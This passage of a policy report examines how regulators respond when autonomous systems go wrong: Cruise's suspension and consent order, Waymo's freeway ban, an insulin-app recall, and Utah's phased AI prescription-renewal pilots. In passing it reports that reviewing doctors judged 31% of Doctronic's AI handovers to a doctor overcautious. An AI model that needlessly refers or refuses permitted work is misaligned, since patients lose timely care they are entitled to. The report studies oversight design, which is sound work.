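Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the federal agency's later settlement with the company, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October but left the drag out of that day's written report. Cruise left the drag out again on 11 October and first described it in a report on 3 November. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

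### The suspension order

The DMV gave two grounds for suspending Cruise's deployment permit:

- **Unsafe performance.** By moving with a pedestrian underneath, the car had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The DMV concluded that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.
- **Misrepresentation.** By failing to disclose the second movement, Cruise had hindered the department's ability to judge whether its vehicles were safe.

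The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing on the same day. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two additional grounds specific to testing: an unreasonable risk to the public, and a practice that made immediate suspension necessary for people's safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Cruise had to stop commercial driverless service until it showed that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The DMV's order set no end date and no crash rate, mileage or test that Cruise had to meet. The company could request a hearing within five days, but the suspension would continue while it waited. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated in violation of the order.

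This open-ended requirement worked better for the unsafe performance than for the misrepresentation. Engineers can rewrite the software that decides when a car pulls over, and testers can check the result, but no comparable test can show whether a company will be candid about its next crash. The DMV still had good reason to treat candour as a safety matter, because it relied on Cruise for the recordings and data it needed to judge everything else.

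California's order did not apply in other states, and Cruise at first said its service elsewhere would continue. It then halted driverless operations across the country before the end of the month (Autoblog, 2023).

### The recall, and the return with human drivers

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the part of its software that detects collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 vehicles, all with the defect. The remedy was an over-the-air update. Cruise had already installed the update in the test cars with human supervisors, and according to *Cruise Llc*, a recall listing on a tracking site, the company would repair every driverless car before returning it to service.

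Cruise had already parked its driverless cars, so this recall took none off the road. It put the defect on the federal record and committed the company to a repair.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles before the update, according to Fox Business. The range is wide because the company had little evidence to base it on. At a million miles a month, there would be one such collision every ten months to about eight years. Testing on public roads would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare before it hurt someone.

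The California Public Utilities Commission pursued Cruise separately for withholding information. Cruise offered $75,000. The commission then asked why the company shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had failed to fully inform the commission. Cruise eventually agreed to pay the higher sum and provide collision reports, and the commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the largest penalty available to the commission. The amount was trivial for a company owned by General Motors, and losing the permits surely mattered far more.

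Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, almost seven months after the suspension, with people in the cars who could take over. The date comes from Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed that August for 1,194 vehicles, which covers software versions older than the restart. In the same month, after a software recall, NHTSA closed an investigation into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise cars. Cruise was therefore still correcting faults in its pre-suspension software while it rebuilt its service.

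### The federal consent order, item by item

NHTSA officials signed the consent order on 26 September 2024. It settled the agency's complaint about the incomplete crash reports, including four about other low-speed crashes. Cruise had since amended those four reports. A separate investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians stayed open.

| Item | What Cruise had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
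| Penalty | Pay $1.5 million | Within 30 days |
| Corrective action plan | Set out changes to procedures, training and practices so that crash reports would be complete and objective | Within 60 days, with revisions 30 days after any comments from NHTSA |
| Mileage by area | Report the number of vehicles, the miles driven and the mode of operation, such as with or without a safety operator, for each zip code | Within 60 days, then every 90 |
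| Software changes | Summarise each material update expected to affect the automated driving | Every 90 days |
| Traffic violations | Report citations and other violations that Cruise knew of | Every 90 days |
| Safety thresholds | Report its safety measures, and the results that would justify keeping, expanding or shrinking its operations | Every 90 days |
| Meetings | Discuss progress with NHTSA, with GM representatives present | Within 30 days, then quarterly, with a closing meeting at least 60 days before the end |
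| Final report | Account for compliance and safety performance, and explain how it would judge safety afterwards | 90 days before the end |

The order was to last two years. NHTSA could extend it by up to another year if it gave written reasons. It could also ask for reports and meetings every 60 days instead of every 90, and take Cruise to federal court over a breach.

The order didn't limit where Cruise could drive or how many cars it could run, so in this report's terms it was special monitoring. Any restriction had to come from the states. The order's most demanding requirement was the report on safety thresholds, because Cruise had to decide in advance which results would make it cut back. But Cruise chose the thresholds, and the order didn't require it to cut back when it crossed one. Still, a regulator that sees a company ignore its own threshold has a clear reason to step in.

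General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The two-year term had begun less than three months earlier, and none of the reports on software, violations and thresholds was due yet. In February 2025 Cruise said its passenger service would not return. GM kept the technology for Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system.

The order also bound Cruise's successors, so GM's decision didn't cancel it, but there was no longer a robotaxi service to monitor. Cruise never regained its California permit to drive without a human. The case is therefore good evidence about how a regulator stops a fleet, but it provides almost no evidence about how a regulator decides to let one drive itself again.

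California's earlier case is slightly more useful for that. In October 2021, a test vehicle belonging to Pony.ai, another driverless-car developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error caused its driving software to shut down. The DMV took away the company's permit. According to the California State Assembly briefing, NHTSA accepted the company's software fix for the three affected vehicles. The DMV restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver, so it evidently did not consider the fix enough to let the cars drive alone.

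### California's new powers, and their use against Waymo

The rules of 28 April 2026 gave the California DMV intermediate options like the one it negotiated with Cruise in August 2023. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The department can also limit a company to certain road types or times of day, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It can apply these limits immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

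The wording of the test for suspending a permit immediately has changed since the Cruise order. In 2023 the DMV could do so if it found that a company's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". It must now find an imminent hazard, which seems harder to show for a fault as rare as the one Cruise described. It can still act immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, so the second ground of the Cruise order would still be available.

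A company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't specify how much data is enough.

The DMV should also hear about problems sooner. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to a manufacturer when its car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notices carry no specified penalty, and are probably most useful as evidence for a later restriction.

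The most prominent use of the new powers so far concerns Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his car sped up as it went through a construction zone with police in the distance, and that he expected to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

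Waymo paused freeway trips in May and recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed the trips on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The repair was a set of software updates meant to improve how the cars recognised and routed around freeway construction, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

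It didn't work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

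On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after finding an imminent hazard. The order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still drive on city streets. To have the restriction lifted, it must submit evidence for the DMV to review that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions.

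Like Cruise, Waymo went further than California required. It stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued freeway testing with trained staff at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The public did not learn of the DMV's order until 17 November, six days after it took effect.

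It is unclear whether this was the first restriction under the new rules. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), that the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" dating from May. But press reports from the summer describe the pause and restart as Waymo's own decisions. Either the department had imposed limits without publicising them, or the spokesman meant the voluntary pause.

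The two freeway pauses differ in who can end them. In July, Waymo apparently decided for itself that its repair was good enough, and the same kind of incident recurred a little over three months later. Since November, it has had to convince the DMV, at least in California. This improves oversight, provided the department has the expertise to judge the evidence.

Waymo also paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026, after its cars drove into flooded streets. A recall over standing water covered more than 3,000 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The same article mentions a federal investigation of Tesla's Cybercab that began a day after the car launched in Austin, though opening an investigation doesn't in itself take a car off the road.

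### An insulin recall that left the automation on

Regulators and manufacturers usually handle a faulty insulin system differently from a faulty robotaxi, because a patient can't go without insulin while engineers look for the cause. A useful comparison with Cruise is a recall of the Omnipod 5, a wearable pump that adjusts background insulin automatically. For meals, the user works out an extra dose with a calculator in the app and confirms it.

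In late 2023 its maker, Insulet, issued a correction for the Android phone version of the app. If a user changed the dose and typed a decimal point first, the app dropped it, so someone who typed ".5" would get 5 units, ten times the intended amount. An overdose like that can cause a seizure or death. The FDA classified the correction as a Class I recall, its most serious category.

Insulet told users to check the dose on the screen before confirming it and to install a corrected version of the app. Typing a zero before the decimal point also avoided the fault. The company didn't tell users to stop using the pump or to turn off its automatic adjustments.

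Leaving the automation on was sensible in this case because the fault was in a calculator that people used by hand, and a patient who switched to manual mode would still have needed that calculator at every meal. The automatic mode also offers some protection because it can reduce background insulin when glucose falls, although it can't remove a dose already delivered.

Under this report's definitions, the overdose was a malfunction, not an autonomous deviation, because the user approved each dose. That approval was also the main safeguard until users installed the update. It was a weak safeguard because someone who has just typed a number expects to see it and may not notice a missing decimal point.

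If the fault were in the automatic adjustments themselves, the manufacturer could instead tell patients to use manual mode, in which the pump delivers a fixed background rate. This is comparable to Waymo putting trained staff back behind the wheel on freeways, because the equipment stays in use and a person takes over the decisions. In manual mode, however, nobody adjusts the rate while the patient sleeps, which may be more dangerous than an algorithm with a rare fault.

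### The argument for stopping everything

The case for halting a whole fleet, or every copy of a device, after one serious deviation has four premises:

1. The system itself caused the harm or made it worse.
2. Every copy runs the same software, so every copy has the fault.
3. Until investigators understand the cause, nobody can know which partial limits would prevent a repeat.
4. An injury can be irreversible, while a pause can be ended at any time.

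If all four are true, the authority should stop everything until someone has found and corrected the cause.

The first premise is only partly true of the Cruise crash. A human driver began it, and the car contributed the second movement, the pull-over. That was enough to justify action, since the pull-over was under Cruise's control and could happen again with a different pedestrian.

The second premise is the main reason to treat software differently from people. A taxi driver's terrible mistake gives a city little reason to suspend other drivers, but if one robotaxi makes such a mistake, the others would probably all do the same in the same situation. Cruise acknowledged this by recalling all 950 vehicles. The danger may still not have been imminent, since Cruise estimated that the situation was extremely rare. But that estimate came from a company that had just lost its regulator's trust,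 and it covered only the one fault Cruise had found.

Much depends on the third premise, on which the Cruise and Waymo cases differ. Cruise's fault could occur wherever there were pedestrians, so no limit on place or speed would have excluded it without ending the service. A smaller fleet would only have made it less frequent. Waymo's failures in November all happened on freeways, and a freeway ban prevents those while it lasts. But Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, which also have construction zones. The ban doesn't remove the risk there, though lower speeds make a mistake less dangerous, which may be why the DMV accepted that risk.

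Critics of blanket suspensions mostly dispute the fourth premise, because withdrawing a system can lead to injuries too. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. At that rate, over a distance in which human drivers would have ten such crashes, Waymo's cars would have about two. A suspension that moved all those trips into ordinary cars would lead to about eight more injury crashes, so it would make people safer only if the new fault would have caused more than eight.

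That calculation favors Waymo. The 82% is the company's own figure and an average over all its passenger service, so it may not apply to freeways. Some passengers would take a train or stay at home instead of taking another car. A good average also can't rule out a rare but severe fault. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly briefing. If a fault caused an average of one serious collision every 100 million miles, there would still be a 54% chance of seeing none in that distance.

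Even so, the objection is sound in principle, and US medical device law reflects it. The FDA cannot order a device recalled from individual patients, who must be warned of the risk instead. Nor can it recall a device from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. The objection is much weaker for robotaxis than for insulin pumps, because a robotaxi passenger can nearly always find another way home.

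A suspension may also be hard to reverse. Cruise's had no end date, and its owner, GM, gave up on the business after about 14 months. GM had other reasons, including the cost of the business and growing competition, so the suspension may not have been decisive. But a company that earns nothing while suspended may not survive until the regulator is satisfied, and any safety benefit from its product is then permanently lost.

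A targeted restriction is therefore better when the authority knows where the fault occurs, can exclude those conditions, and trusts the information it has. None of this was true of the DMV in October 2023. The fault could recur on almost any street, and the department had needed ten days and another agency's help to learn that the car had moved at all. Suspending the whole driverless fleet was right on that evidence, even if Cruise's cars were on average safer than human drivers.

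## Conditional deployment: permission that widens in stages

Where a targeted restriction narrows a permission, conditional deployment usually starts with a narrow one, which the authority widens as evidence comes in.

A conditional deployment provides a service to customers, though it can look like a clinical trial. It often has no comparison group and may continue if it goes well. A trial is research that follows a fixed protocol, usually compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't, and ends once it has answered its question.

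The limits in a conditional deployment bind the operator, and everyone involved expects them to change. Ordinary product approval can also include limits, such as a label that restricts a device to adults, but those apply to every buyer and stay until the manufacturer applies to change them. A doctor can often lawfully go beyond them for an individual patient.

Conditional deployment differs from a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes to the software rather than to the permission. If a company updates its software halfway through a stage, the evidence from before the update is about a somewhat different product.

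### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic is a US company that offers free medical chats with an AI and paid video visits with doctors. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company's software would be the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the Department of Commerce, temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI. The office's terms with Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft".

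Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. The waiver covers only renewals and applies only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Patients can still sue. Federal law still applies, and according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, so the pilot depends partly on a federal decision that Utah doesn't control.

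To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to intervene. The software is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

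It may renew only about 190 listed drugs. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that is only loosely true, because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Doctors ordinarily check patients on both drugs with periodic blood tests, and the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin.

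Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the number of renewals it approved and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. If it becomes aware that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too, but the agreement sets no specific deadline. A patient who ends up in hospital after a bad renewal may never tell the company.

If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company's protection ends when notice arrives. Utah's power to cancel is probably the most valuable safeguard in the agreement. It is much easier to use than the power of California's motor vehicle department, which needed specific grounds to suspend Cruise.

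### The three phases

The agreement reduces human review in three steps:

- **Phase One:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase Two:** for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and doctors review every one afterwards.
- **Phase Three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a doctor.

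In Phase Two, clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and random sampling begins only in Phase Three. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026), matches the agreement on both points, but some press accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on Politico, omitted Phase Two and described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, followed by autonomous renewals in that class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described Phase Two as a check of 10% of cases.

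Phase One gives more protection if the state counts the 250 separately for each class of drug, because that would guarantee that a doctor reviews 250 renewals of blood thinners. With a single count of 250 patients, nearly all of them could be taking allergy tablets or blood pressure drugs, and hardly any a blood thinner.

The agreement also lists measures for Phase One, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Under a literal reading, Phase One ends once 250 patients have gone through it. The April letter is stricter, because it requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two begins. But the letter doesn't define that term, so the Office must judge whether Doctronic has met the requirement.

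The pilot was still in Phase One around August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement ran for 12 months from signature, so it was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year. The public record doesn't show whether the Office did, or which phase applied in December. The phase should be easy to look up, because the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies to publish a pilot's current phase and the dates it changed phase.

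As long as the pilot stayed in Phase One, a doctor reviewed and approved every renewal before it went through, so none could be an autonomous deviation by this report's definition. The January announcement described something the software was not yet doing.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of those handovers overcautious.

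A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports an agreement rate of 97%, with a case counted as appropriate if either doctor thought it was.

In round numbers, out of every 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor questioned the renewal, but the second accepted it | 43 |
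| Both doctors questioned the renewal | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that both doctors questioned aren't necessarily mistakes, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may approve the renewal after seeing the result. But once the AI sends renewals by itself, nobody will ask for the test before the patient gets the drug.

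The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which Fierce Healthcare gives as the reason for the gap between 91% and 97%, is unlikely to explain all of it. If the first doctors had raised their doubts at random, the second doctors would have shared about 9% of them, but they shared about a third. The second doctors may have been swayed by knowing that a colleague had hesitated, but some of the doubts were probably well founded.

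The figures have other limits. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the Office has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the AI failed to discover it, both the AI and the doctor would approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Dr Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Board, raised this problem in May, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The percentages also measure only agreement between the doctors and the AI. They don't show whether patients took their medicine more regularly or came to harm, or how reliably a reviewing doctor catches an error.

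The state's other evidence is fairly modest. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team had also deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and found potential weaknesses. The Office believed that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the chance of harm to typical users, and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This offers some reassurance about honest patients, but less about someone who lies to get a drug the system is allowed to dispense.

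Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has cited the 99.2% figure in the AI's favour and that critics have objected that the finding wasn't peer-reviewed. A bigger problem is that the study covered urgent care rather than the renewal of long-term medicines. When doctors reviewed actual renewals, the first reviewer agreed 91% of the time. The difference means that a result from one task is a poor guide to how closely people need to supervise another, not that the software got worse.

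Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office sensibly said it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution. Doctors could easily agree less often with an AI that approves more of the doubtful cases than with the version they reviewed, and the terms of the agreement don't require a phase to restart after an update. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned more broadly in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

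### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

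The letter objected to the pilot's design and to how the state had introduced it. It didn't cite a patient who had been harmed or a renewal that had gone wrong.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Board is an advisory body, so it couldn't order a suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It also complained that the Board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The Board responded on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter at a public meeting, and asked for a joint meeting about the AI pilots.

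Much of the dispute is about whether a doctor who reads an AI-compiled file is reassessing the patient. The Office argued in its May memorandum that ordinary care is often no better. Covering doctors approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office conceded, however, that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them. The pilot is for patients with long-term illnesses, and the Office also conceded that a full medical history matters most in this kind of case.

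The state was probably right not to suspend. No incident had occurred, a doctor approved each action, and stopping in the most heavily supervised phase would have ended evidence collection without removing much risk. But the state's answer only works for Phase One. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the advocacy group, also made this point, warning that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". A better reply to the Board would have set out the results Doctronic needed before Phase Two could start.

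### How the state tightened the terms

The Office did change course in other ways. In a memorandum of 6 May, it considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record, because Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not test results or doctors' notes. Under the strictest of three options, the AI could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free video visit with a doctor. Under the middle option, Doctronic would have to recommend these steps and record the reason if the patient declined both. The third option was to change nothing.

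The Office recommended the middle option. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and worried that a strict rule would shut out the people the pilot was most likely to help. It also argued that a strict rule would add little safety, since the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. That second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the list includes metformin and levothyroxine. Under the middle option, a patient who declines both steps can still get a renewal from an AI that has never seen their test results.

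The memorandum proposed firmer conditions for particular drugs:

- **Flecainide**, for irregular heartbeat, would come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting, would need questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90.
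- **Steroids** in short tapering courses would be off limits to autonomous renewal. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.
- **Chlorthalidone**, for high blood pressure, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This is a targeted restriction in this report's terms, though it was prompted by criticism rather than an incident. It also suggests that the original vetting missed something. Several Utah clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it.

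The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped a claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, but a patient gains little from that if the terms of service block the claim.

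### A later pilot with pass marks

Utah announced three more health pilots in October 2026. One of them lets an AI from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribe acne creams and gels from photographs of the patient's face. It can write a patient's first prescription, which Doctronic's AI can't, but it is limited to eight topical medicines.

Nolla's pilot has the same three phases with smaller numbers. Doctors review prescriptions before release for the first 100 patients and after release for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. The important difference is in the conditions for moving to the next phase. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), doctors must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must catch every "hard stop", a case it has to hand to a doctor because the patient doesn't qualify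 for the drug. The Office must also approve the move.

The rule on hard stops is the better of the two. A dangerous error can go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of easy cases, but under this rule a single missed hard stop prevents the pilot from moving to the next stage.

The 95% rule needs a more careful definition. If Utah applied it to Doctronic's first five months, the software would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%). Two doctors review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first phase, so somebody will have to decide how to count cases where they disagree.

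HealthDay reports that Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This is clearly better than having the company's own doctors assess its software.

### Time limits in the UK, and the FDA's proposal

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. It can work alongside a dermatologist who checks its results, or decide by itself that a lesion is harmless and that the patient doesn't need an urgent appointment. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, recommended DERM for three years while the company and the NHS collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence was how well DERM works on black and brown skin.

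This is conditional deployment with a time limit. NICE will review the evidence after a set period, whereas Utah reduces supervision as the number of patients grows. A time limit suits this kind of software because a missed melanoma may not be discovered for months, so a phase that ended after a few hundred patients could be over before the worst errors were found. But a time limit alone doesn't make supervision closer at the beginning, when people know least about the system. NICE also has less power than Utah. It can withdraw its recommendation, but only the MHRA can order the company to stop supplying the device.

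The UK's National Commission recommended stronger assurance after release, which would make staged permission easier to run but wouldn't in itself limit what a product does on its own.

Utah's approach is also relevant to the trade-off raised in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. Utah can reasonably start with thin evidence partly because it can cancel for any reason, while the FDA has much narrower powers to recall a device or suspend its approval. If the FDA accepts more uncertainty at the start without a quicker way to stop a device, it will take on the risk in Utah's approach without the main safeguard.

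### Using stages after a deviation

All of these arrangements were designed for systems with no known fault. Utah didn't write its phases in response to a bad renewal, and NICE didn't set its time limit because DERM had missed a cancer. Parts of these arrangements would still be useful after an incident.

The most useful option is moving back a phase. If Doctronic's software were in Phase Three and renewed a drug it shouldn't have, the Office could require a doctor to approve every renewal again. Patients would keep getting their medicines, and the doctors would already know the procedure. The Office could respond even more narrowly by removing just one drug from the permitted list. The agreement allows either step, since it requires Doctronic to follow any additional safeguards the Office prescribes.

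But the agreement doesn't specify when to use that power, and no event automatically returns the software to an earlier phase. A trigger would be easy to add. For example, if a renewal puts a patient in hospital, every drug in that class could return to review before action until the Office has seen the cause. Officials would then not have to negotiate with the company in the first days after an incident, when they know least.

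The patient counts are poorly suited to testing an AI after a deviation. Phase One tests whether the AI generally makes the decisions a doctor would make, but after a deviation it is more pressing to find out whether one particular fault is gone. Suppose the software renewed a blood thinner for a patient who was about to have surgery. If the Office repeated Phase One in full, the next 250 patients might not include anyone on a blood thinner with an operation coming up, so the software could get every case right and still have the fault. Testers would have to deliberately give the corrected software many variations of that situation.

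An incident is also a reason to rely less on the company's own figures. In a first deployment, a state can reasonably begin with reviews by the company's doctors and check them later. After an incident, the reviewers should work for someone other than the company, because the company has more to lose from an unfavourable finding and the authority may already have reason to doubt the company's account, as California did with Cruise. Nolla's pilot, which uses a physician chosen by the medical board, is already closer to this arrangement than Doctronic's is.

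## Special monitoring: what is measured, how often, and how soon it detects a problem

If a system keeps running after a deviation, someone has to watch it more closely than before. Special monitoring differs from routine post-market surveillance in its reason, intensity, recipient and end date:

| | Routine post-market surveillance | Special monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The product is in use | A stated concern about this system, such as an incident |
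| Intensity | Complaints, injury reports, periodic summaries | Extra data, larger samples, shorter intervals |
| Recipient | Mainly the manufacturer, which passes on serious events | The authority or committee that asked for it |
| End date | None while the product is in use | A date or condition that the authority sets at the start |

NHTSA's reporting terms for Cruise had all four features of special monitoring. A rule that covers every product of one type is routine surveillance, even if it is strict.

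### Section 522 orders in the United States

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale. The agency can issue the order when it authorises the device or at any time afterwards. According to FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program*, the device must be in class II or III (moderate or high risk) and meet one of four criteria:

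- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- it stays in the body for more than a year;
- it sustains or supports life and patients use it outside a hospital or similar facility.

An incident isn't one of the criteria for a Section 522 order, but most medical AI that acts alone and could badly hurt someone would meet the first criterion. Timing is a bigger problem, because the manufacturer has 30 days to propose a plan and up to 15 months from the order to start the study. The order is therefore of little use in the first weeks after an incident. The study can run for up to 36 months, or longer in some cases.

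In April 2026, the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 22 active orders. Four cover automated insulin dosing: Insulet's SmartAdjust (the algorithm in the Omnipod 5), Tandem's Control-IQ, Beta Bionics' iLet and the DEKA Loop. None of the 22 covers a radiology device, although radiology devices make up about 76% of authorised AI devices, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing real-time monitoring of clinical AI*.

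The list doesn't label devices as AI and leaves out inactive orders, so it can't show how often the FDA has ever used this power on AI. Even if all four insulin systems count as AI, they are very few compared with the 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

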